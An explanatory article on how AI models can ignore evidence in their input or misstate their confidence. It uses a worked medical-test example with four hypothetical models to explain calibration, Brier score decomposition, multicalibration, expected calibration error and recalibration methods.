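# Insensitivity to input and miscalibrated confidence in AI models

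## What is the difference between ignoring evidence and misjudging certainty?

Input insensitivity and miscalibrated confidence are two faults in how an AI model handles evidence. A model is insensitive to its input if its answer stays the same when relevant evidence in the input changes. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice it requires. If the model answers "two months" because most leases require two months, and would give that answer whatever this lease required, it has this fault even if two months is correct. Miscalibrated confidence is a mismatch between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a model bases its answers on the text of each lease but gets one in five wrong while stating 99% certainty every time, its confidence is miscalibrated even though it is sensitive to its input.

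Evidence here means the part of the input that bears on whether an answer is true, such as a document, an image, a test result or a dataset. Philosophers use the word more broadly, but with the same core meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence as the kind of thing that can make a difference to what one is justified in believing. Ignoring evidence and misjudging certainty are easy to confuse because both can produce a confident wrong answer. A medical test is a good example for distinguishing them because anyone can work out the right answer by counting.

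### A test on 1,000 patients

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an illness, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones. Then 180 of the ill patients test positive and 20 test negative, while 80 of the 800 well patients test positive and 720 test negative. In total, 260 patients test positive and 180 of them are ill, so a patient who tests positive has a 69% chance of being ill. The other 740 test negative and 20 of them are ill, so a patient who tests negative has a 3% chance.

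The probability before the test, 20%, is the prior. The probability after it, 69% or 3%, is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of a particular result if the patient is ill. Bayes' theorem is the rule for calculating the posterior from the prior. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) defines these terms and reviews explanations for why people find counts of patients easier to handle than percentages. One explanation is that the counts already include the prior (200 ill and 800 well), so people don't have to account for it separately.

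The theorem is shortest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is among the ill with how probable it is among the well. For a positive result that is 90% over 10%, or 9; for a negative one it is 10% over 90%, or 1/9. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

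After a positive result, the odds of illness are 1/4 × 9 = 9/4, or nine ill patients for every four well ones, which is a probability of 69%. After a negative result, the odds are 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36, which is a probability of just under 3%.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence separately from what anyone believed beforehand. A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it carries no information. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What is Evidence?*, a machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers is no help if it beeps just as often at losing ones. A model that ignores this beep is not making a mistake. Input insensitivity concerns evidence whose ratio is far from 1.

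### Four models that read the test

Now give each patient's result to four AI models and ask each model for the probability that the patient is ill.

| Model | After a positive result | After a negative result | Does the result change the figure? | Do the figures match the frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | No | Yes |
| B | 69% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 95% | 1% | Yes | No |
| D | 50% | 50% | No | No |

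Model A repeats the prior and ignores the test. It gives 1,000 patients a 20% probability of illness, which matches the overall rate because 200 of them are ill. But 20% is wrong for every patient with a test result, since the correct probability is either 69% or 3%, depending on the result.

Model B does what Bayes' theorem requires and has neither fault.

Model C adjusts its probabilities in the right direction but too far. Of the patients to whom it gives a 95% probability of illness, only 69% are ill, and of those to whom it gives 1%, nearly 3% are. The overstatement is larger than it looks in percentages. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, reaching that level requires a likelihood ratio of 76, but the test provides only 9.

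Model D has both faults. It ignores the result, and it puts the chance of illness at 50% in a group where one patient in five is ill. Someone who knows only how common this illness is should answer 20%, although 50% is often taken as a neutral way of admitting ignorance.

### From evidence to credence to report

Each figure in the table stands at the end of a chain. Yudkowsky's essay follows such a chain for a pair of untied shoelaces. Light bounces off the laces and reaches the eye, the brain forms a belief, and the person may then mention the laces to a friend on the phone, for whom the words are evidence in turn. For the patients the chain runs:

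illness → test result → credence → stated confidence

Credence is the probability that a person or model actually assigns to a claim, whatever probability they report. Confidence is the probability that a model reports, either in words or through the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens (the words and pieces of words that make up its text). The link from illness to test result depends on the quality of the test, which a model reading the result cannot improve. The model can go wrong in the other two links, from test result to credence and from credence to confidence.

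A model is insensitive to input when its credence does not depend on the test result. Yudkowsky compares this to blindness, since an eye would be blind if its retina ended up in the same state whatever light came in. A model misstates its certainty when the confidence it reports differs from its credence, as when its credence is 69% and its output is "95%". In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the term "faithful uncertainty" for a match between the two, where a model hedges when it is unsure and only then.

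The figures alone do not always show which link has failed. Model C's 95% could be an accurate report of a credence that moved too far because the model overweights the test, or an inflated report of a correct 69%. Either would make the model miscalibrated, because calibration compares the report with the illness and ignores the credence in between. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes "faithful calibration", which compares a model's words with its internal confidence, from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with whether the answers are correct. Model A is ambiguous in a similar way, since its credence might move to 69% while its output stays at 20%. The simplest reading is that Model A's fault lies between result and credence, and Model C's between credence and report.

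All this assumes that a model has credences, which is open to dispute. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally. They find it plausible that such credences exist, but consider the evidence so far inconclusive. Researchers estimate a credence by asking the model for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer, or by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" after a statement. These methods may not agree, and Keeling and Street warn that all of them could fail to measure the credence even if there is one. A reader who doubts that models believe anything can still use the chain with a weaker definition of credence, also from Yona and colleagues, in which a model is confident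 of an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again.

### What calibration and sensitivity are facts about

The standard definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a long run of forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster used. Calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes over many cases, so rain on a single 30% day does not show that the forecast was bad.

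Calibration is also a modest standard. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will meet it, and Model A does the same with patients. Calibration does not measure accuracy either. The entry on *Calibration* in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, compares two people who predict which of two things will happen. One is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence, which is perfect calibration. The other is right 90% of the time and claims 99% confidence, so this person predicts better but is less well calibrated.

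Sensitivity is a fact about what the model would have reported if the input had been different. (Doctors use the same word for the share of ill patients whom a test catches, here 90%. That is a property of the test, whereas sensitivity here is a property of the model that reads the test.) Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *The Bottom Line*, illustrates the idea with two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires an arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability of 85% for box B. Both pages favour the same box and may cite some of the same signs. But if the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number while the arguer would have written the same sentence, so only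 the inquirer's page gives a reader evidence about where the diamond is.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turn this into a formula. They take one question together with two different sets of evidence and require that

change in confidence ≈ change in the true probability

In that definition, the probability is the model's own chance of answering correctly, but the definition also applies to the chance that a patient is ill. The true chance of illness is about 66 percentage points higher after a positive result than after a negative one. Model B's reported probability rises by 66 points, Model C's rises by 94, and those of Models A and D don't change. Model C therefore responds to its input, but it lacks full evidence sensitivity, which requires a change of the right size and direction.

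A hospital can check a model's calibration using a log of its reported probabilities and the patients' outcomes, but the same log can mislead about the model's sensitivity to input. Suppose the model reports high probabilities for patients who tested positive and low ones for the others. It may have used the test result, or it may equally have used the referral letter, which describes symptoms that tend to go with a positive result. To find out which, someone has to change the test result on the chart, keep the letter the same, and see whether the probability changes.

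### Reacting to changes that do not matter

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined both failures for image classifiers. Their definitions rely on an oracle, such as a human judge, that gives the correct class of any image. A change to an image is "semantic" if it changes the oracle's answer and a "nuisance" if it does not. A classifier is too invariant when its output stays the same after a semantic change, and too sensitive when a nuisance change alters its output.

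Replacing "positive" with "negative" on a patient's chart is a semantic change, while replacing "the test came back positive" with "positive test result" is a nuisance change that should not affect the probability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examines nuisance changes in language models, which can answer a question and its paraphrase differently. The paper suggests that models rely partly on surface patterns in the wording, so a small variation triggers different associations even when the model has the knowledge it needs. In practice, the quality of an answer then depends on how a person writes, which varies with dialect and command of the language.

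A model can both ignore evidence and misjudge certainty. It may give a probability of 20% for one wording of a question and 35% for another, yet give the same two figures whatever the test result is. How often a model changes its answer is therefore a poor measure of whether it uses its evidence.

### Knowledge from training as a competitor

Models A and D ignore the test because the example stipulates it, but a language model can give an answer that doesn't depend on the input by drawing on what it learned in training. As Keeling and Street explain, training consists of predicting the next token in vast amounts of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error; a model that learns to complete "Paris is the capital of" has learned a fact. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*,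 calls knowledge in the weights "parametric" and knowledge in the input "contextual", and when the two conflict, the model's answer may follow either.

A model's stored knowledge is much like the prior in the patient example, and the model should not discard it. A model that adopted whatever its input claimed would also adopt the input's mistakes. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that blindly following the input and relying only on memory can both do harm, and that the right balance depends on the task.

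For the same reason, an unchanged answer does not by itself prove input insensitivity. Suppose that only 1% of the patients are ill and the test is as before. A positive result now raises the probability of illness to about 8%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. A model that must answer "ill" or "well" should answer "well" both times, even though its credence in illness is about seventy times as high after a positive result as after a negative one.

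## Can a model be well calibrated and still ignore its input?

Yes, Model A is perfectly calibrated even though it reports 20% for every patient. Model C responds to the test but is miscalibrated, so neither fault implies the other. The faults also differ in how much harm they do and in whether anyone can correct them using the model's reports alone. A formula from weather forecasting makes both differences precise.

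### What each fault adds to the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of illness and the outcome, where illness counts as 1 and health as 0. Lower scores are better. When a model gives a patient a 95% chance of being ill, the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025 if the patient is ill and 0.95² = 0.9025 if the patient is well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

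To split the score, take all the patients who receive the same report P, and let f be the fraction of them who are ill. Their average squared error is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = (P − f)² + f(1 − f)

since both sides multiply out to f − 2fP + P². The term (P − f)² is zero when the report matches the frequency. The term f(1 − f) does not contain P, so no choice of report can reduce it as long as these patients all get the same one. This algebra also explains why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Put a forecaster's own credence in place of f, and the expected score is lowest when P equals that credence.

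Now average over all the groups, weighting each by its size. The average of (P − f)² is the calibration error. For the other term, let b be the base rate, the fraction of all patients who are ill. The average of f is b, and the average of f² is b² plus the variance of f between groups. The average of f(1 − f) is therefore b(1 − b) minus that variance. The variance is the resolution, which measures how far the reports separate patients with different chances of illness, and b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which depends only on the patients. So:

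Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives it by comparing three sets of forecasts: the ones the forecaster issued, a recalibrated set that replaces each report with the observed frequency f, and a set that always gives the base rate. The calibration error is how much recalibrating improves the score. The resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base-rate forecasts, and the uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecasts.

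The uncertainty for the 1,000 patients is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 for every model. Model B assigns one probability to the 26% who test positive and another to the 74% who test negative, so its resolution is 0.26 × (0.692 − 0.2)² + 0.74 × (0.027 − 0.2)² = 0.085. Model C sorts the patients into the same two groups, so it has the same resolution. Its calibration error is 0.26 × (0.95 − 0.692)² + 0.74 × (0.01 − 0.027)² = 0.017, nearly all of it from the patients who test positive.

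| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.090 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and still scores much worse than Model C. Ignoring the test worsens Model A's score by 0.085, about five times as much as overstating the test worsens Model C's. This ratio is not a general rule. Poor calibration worsens Model D's score by 0.090, slightly more than ignoring the test does.

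### More and less refined forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call the forecaster who always gives the base rate well calibrated "but clearly useless". They compare calibrated forecasters by what they call refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could use the first one's forecasts, perhaps with the help of a random device, to produce calibrated forecasts with the same statistical pattern as the second's. Model B is more refined than Model A because anyone can turn B's reports into A's by replacing each figure with 20%, but nobody can turn A's into B's. A random device could change some of A's 20%s to 69%, but the 69%s would fall on positive and negative tests alike. The constant base rate is the least refined calibrated forecast, and the most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

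Refinement does not rank every pair of calibrated models, because two models that use different tests may each have information that the other lacks. Averaging such models is risky, since the average of two calibrated forecasters may not be calibrated, as DeGroot and Fienberg point out. For example, averaging A and B gives patients who test positive a 45% chance of being ill, when 69% of them are ill.

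Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same three terms for every strictly proper score (one for which the true probability is the only report with the best expected score), not just those that square the errors, and for questions with more than two possible outcomes. But he warns that a score may rank a badly calibrated forecaster above or below a less informed one. For example, a more extreme version of Model C might give 99.9% after a positive test and 0.1% after a negative one. Its Brier score is 0.100, which beats Model A's 0.160. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, Model A does better, with 0.50 against the extreme model's 0.69, because this score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer far more heavily.

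Calibrated forecasts with little information also occur in practice. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, examined forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. But accuracy dropped sharply from forecasts for the current quarter to forecasts for the next, and he traced the drop to a loss of resolution, which a check of calibration alone would not have detected.

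A model can have positive resolution and still ignore a particular piece of evidence. If its reports never change, its resolution is zero, but positive resolution could come from anything in the input that is correlated with illness, such as the referral letter. Siegert's work suggests that comparing the forecasts with a stronger baseline than the base rate would partly address this. He analysed forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score for forecasts of a quantity. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast from the previous year's temperature, so the simple forecast could account for nearly half of the apparent skill. Similarly, a hospital could compare a model that has both the letter and the test result with one that has only the letter.

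### Calibration without any knowledge

Model A knows the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing it. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster never randomises, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and prevent calibration. For example, the opponent can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it is given. But if the forecaster may choose partly at random, and the opponent cannot foresee the draw, the forecaster can bring stated probabilities and frequencies as close together as desired, whatever weather the opponent picks.

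Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, also titled *Calibration*, gives a short proof. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and its loss is the calibration error. If Nature has to announce its strategy first, including any randomising it plans to do, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough run, this keeps the expected calibration error to at most 1/k. The minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, and it implies that announcing first is no disadvantage to a player who may randomise. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that keeps the expected error within the same bound without knowing Nature's plan.

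Such a forecaster needs the record of past forecasts and outcomes, but not a barometer or a theory of weather. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, show that the calibration error of the randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. They also show that this is the best possible rate in general.

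The theorem applies to a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model that answers unrelated questions usually gets no such feedback, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an ignorant model to be calibrated. It does show that a good calibration record doesn't prove knowledge of the subject, because a forecaster can achieve one without any. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that anyone who wants to identify expertise should use the Brier score, since a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small.

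Stricter tests of a single forecaster have a similar problem. The 2011 survey reports Sandroni's theorem that if a test ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably. The survey describes comparing several forecasters as one way around this. Feinberg and Stewart's "cross-calibration" test checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the cases to which another forecaster gave a particular probability. Model A fails this test because its 20% is plainly wrong for the patients to whom Model B gives 69%.

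### What a correction to the reports can repair

Recalibration corrects a model's stated probabilities with a fixed function fitted to past outcomes. For Model C, the function replaces 95% with 69% and 1% with 3%, which turns it into Model B. Applying the correction requires no access to the patients or their tests, because C's two probabilities already separate the positive test results from the negative ones.

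No such function exists for Model A. A function gives one output for each input, and the input here is 20% for everyone, so patients with positive and negative tests will still get the same figure after any correction. The best single figure is 20%, which Model A already reports. Recalibrating Model D changes its output from 50% to 20%, the same as Model A's. This corrects its calibration but leaves it as insensitive to the test as before.

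Foster and Hart (2026) state the general result in *Proper Calibeating*. If cases stay grouped by the forecaster's original reports and each group can be given a new probability, the Brier score is lowest when each group gets its observed frequency. That score equals uncertainty minus resolution. The same assignment is also best under every other proper scoring rule, so switching to another one would not help Model A. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution.

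The argument covers only the information in the reports. If Model A's credence rises to 69% after a positive test but its output stays at 20%, the information missing from the output still exists inside the model, and someone who can measure the credence might recover it. If the credence doesn't change either, the only way to recover the information is to go back to the test result.

Repairing Model C has its own limit, because the person fitting the function needs outcomes from cases like the new ones. Foster and Hart describe a procedure that replaces each probability a forecaster gives with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same probability. As outcomes accumulate, Model C's 95% moves towards 69%, but before the first outcome arrives there is nothing to average.

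An archive can also differ from the conditions in which a model is used. Bröcker notes that the frequency reading of forecasts assumes records collected under more or less stationary conditions. If the function fitted to Model C is used at a clinic where only 1% of the patients are ill, it still outputs 69% after a positive test, although only 8% of the patients who test positive there are ill. Its Brier score at this clinic is 0.050, slightly worse than the 0.046 of Model A, whose forecast of 20% is also far too high.

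A small archive can also make recalibration look better than it is. If nearly every patient has a slightly different report, each group contains one patient, and the observed frequency is 0 or 1. Recalibration then looks perfect on the archive and fails on the next patient. Another of Bröcker's papers, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, shows that the decomposition, when computed from a sample, generally overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score.

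### Calibration within groups

If the trouble with Model A is that one figure covers two very different groups, an obvious response is to demand calibration inside each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. Start with a list of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance. For every group on the list, and for every probability that the model reports within it, the average true probability must be within the tolerance of the report. (The formal definition makes an exception for very small sets of cases.)

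Their concern was fairness. In their example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage, and people in one community are on average less likely to repay. A learning algorithm might be fitted mainly to other applicants and give everyone in this community the same low probability, just as Model A gives all patients the same one. If that probability is the community's average, the predictions are calibrated for the community, yet the bank turns down applicants who would have repaid.

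Model A fails when the list includes "tested positive" and "tested negative", because its 20% prediction is 49 points too low among the positive tests and 17 points too high among the negative ones. Model B passes. Model C passes only if the tolerance is wide enough to allow its 26-point error among the positive tests.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also describe a way to repair such a model. Their method searches for a group, and a reported probability within that group, where the report is off by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions towards the correct average and repeats the search until no violation remains. The method turns Model A into Model B in two steps, moving the predictions for positive tests to about 69% and those for negative tests to about 3%. This is consistent with the argument about recalibration, because the correction uses the patient's test result, which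 Model A ignored, as well as the model's report.

Multicalibration also barely reduces accuracy. For any existing predictor, there is provably a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is worse by less than six times the tolerance. Any large changes made to the predictions in the process improve accuracy.

The method needs cases with known outcomes and enough information to tell which groups each case belongs to. An error as large as Model A's takes few cases to spot. Of 20 patients who test positive, about 14 will be ill, whereas a 20% chance implies 4. Guaranteeing a small error in every group on a long list is harder. The number of cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles it. But halving the allowed error multiplies it by about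 45, and smaller groups raise it further. The computing time of their general method grows in proportion to the number of groups.

### Variation hidden behind one confidence level

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, ask how much the true probabilities vary among cases that receive the same confidence, whereas multicalibration starts from a list of groups. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. Half of the group might be certain to have cancer while the other half has a 20% risk, so the model's figure would be wrong for everyone. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all confidence levels.

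With the Brier score, this gives a second way to divide the total:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the loss that remains even if the model reports the true probability for every case. If the test is the only evidence about the patients, this loss is 0.075, which is Model B's score. The grouping loss is the resolution that a model could have achieved but did not. It is 0.085 for Models A and D and zero for Models B and C. Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the errors for both outcomes, "ill" and "well", so their figures would be twice as large.

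Nobody can observe a patient's true probability of illness, only whether the patient turned out to be ill. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate grouping loss by taking cases with similar confidence, splitting them into regions by their features, and comparing how often the event occurs in each region. If a model gives 70% confidence to cases in two equally large regions, and the event occurs in 60% of cases in one and 80% in the other, there is some grouping loss. The differences between regions give a lower bound on the loss, because true probabilities may also vary within each region. To find the regions, they use one part of the data to fit a decision tree, which splits cases by yes-or-no questions about their features. They then measure the frequencies on the other part, so that chance patterns in the first part aren't mistaken for grouping loss.

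The team tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys and origami. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration left it unchanged. One recalibrated classifier was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, but the errors cancelled out in the average. On ordinary photographs, the team found little or no grouping loss. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on five topics that were new to it but no evidence of any on the five from its training. These networks are far smaller than current language models, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the loss is today.

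Estimating grouping loss requires many outcomes at each confidence level, because every region needs enough cases to give a usable frequency. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen per region. The estimate also requires features that carry the relevant difference. Their experiments took these features from the network's second-to-last layer, which could hide complete insensitivity. If a model like A discards the test result early in its processing, its inner layers will look alike for positive and negative tests, and no split on them will separate the patients. Detecting this fault requires features taken from the input.

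### Why someone still has to choose the groups

Multicalibration requires a list of groups, and an estimate of grouping loss requires a set of features to split on. A poor choice of either can make an uninformed model look good. The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra gives an example in which the weather alternates between two dry days and two rainy days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, and someone checking the forecasts will notice this only if they group the days by the weather just before them.

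Requiring calibration for every possible group would not work, because each patient would then be a group of one and the model would have to predict every outcome perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and picks out a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. The researchers therefore require calibration only for groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. If the hospital never recorded the test results, no choice of groups will reveal that the model ignored them.

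Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the choice depends on the purpose of the forecast. He argues that calibration is always relative to a set of cases, and that it lets people predict how many events in the set will occur but not which ones. Model A's reports add up to 200, the correct number of ill patients, which is enough for ordering medicine. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs calibration within each group of patients with the same test result.

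Even calibration within the right groups does not prove that a model uses the test result. Kilbertus and colleagues criticize every criterion that relies only on how predictions, outcomes and features occur together, because such criteria do not show what caused what. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. If the symptoms in the referral letters matched the test result in every case on record, a model that read only the letters could be calibrated within both groups and have no measurable grouping loss.

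## How is calibration measured, and what do the scores miss?

Each report given to the 1,000 patients went to a large group, so we could count how many people in that group were ill. A language model may use dozens of confidence levels across a few hundred unrelated questions, which leaves too few answers at each level to estimate accuracy. The usual solution is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

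### Expected calibration error by hand

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it does not show that this model is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. Many researchers therefore also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 78% − 71% = 7 points here.

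The model gets 71 of the 100 questions right. If it had stated 71% confidence every time, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be as uninformative as Model A's. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that always predicting the overall proportions minimises every common version of ECE, and advises reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule.

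### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can change the ECE a lot. If a single bin covers all confidences from 50% to 100%, the overconfidence and underconfidence in the example partly cancel, and the ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.07. If the 100 confidences all differ very slightly and each answer gets its own bin, the accuracy in every bin is 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to 0.37.

Small samples push the ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, often six or eight will be right instead of seven, and either result counts as calibration error. The average gap is 0.11, the same as for the miscalibrated model above. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it is about 0.01. A study with few questions and many bins will therefore find miscalibration even where there is none.

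One remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, so none is nearly empty. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten of these. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Because papers bin answers differently, their ECE figures are only roughly comparable.

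ECE can depend on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model gives a 49% probability to 100 claims that are all false and 51% to 100 claims that are all true. With a bin edge at 50%, the ECE is 0.49, but with one bin from 40% to 60%, it is 0. Smooth calibration measures avoid this jump by comparing each confidence level with a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby levels. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use one of them, smECE, for their calibration plots. Another measure, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.01, because moving every probability to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated.

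These remedies make the measurement more stable, but a model that states 71% every time still gets a perfect result.

### What each score rewards

The four models from the medical example show how much the choice of score matters. The AUROC is the chance that a model reports a higher probability of illness for a randomly chosen ill patient than for a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting as half. Lower is better for the other three scores.

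| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 20%) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B (69% or 3%) | 0 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| C (95% or 1%) | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| D (always 50%) | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ECE ranks Model A above Model C, although C has better Brier and log scores. AUROC, by contrast, ignores calibration. It depends only on the order of the reports, so Models B and C tie, and a model that reported 2% after a positive test and 1% after a negative one would tie with them.

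The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and resolution, but a poor score does not show whether the model was poorly calibrated, had poor resolution, or was given hard questions. The log score also has no upper limit, so a single false claim made with 100% confidence makes the average infinite.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

All of these scores need a confidence figure for each answer. Researchers get one from a language model's token probabilities, a number written in its output, or the agreement among repeated answers.

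The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues divide this by the total for all the permitted answers. A correct free-text answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to word it, so for free text they instead ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, the confidence is 0.60/0.75 = 80%.

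Companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. These numbers tend to be coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers multiplies the cost, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

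*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on trivia questions using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered about 60% of the questions correctly.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The stated numbers and the token probabilities are about equally miscalibrated, but the token probabilities are much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This model therefore had information about its own reliability that its stated numbers did not reflect.

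The ranking of the methods varies. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They also warn that written reasoning distorts token probabilities. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, however bad the reasoning was.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

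Recalibration methods differ mainly in the shape of the function they fit to past outcomes. Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, T. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before this conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order, so the most probable answer stays the same.

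With two options, this amounts to dividing the log odds by T. Correcting Model C's 95% to 69% requires a T of 3.6, while correcting its 1% to 3% requires a T of only 1.3, so no single temperature can correct both.

Platt scaling has two parameters. In the form that Silva Filho and colleagues give, a report s becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))

where m is the report that the function turns into 50% and w sets how steeply the curve rises there. With w = 4.7 and m = 0.78, it turns 95% into 69% and 1% into 3%, which repairs Model C completely.

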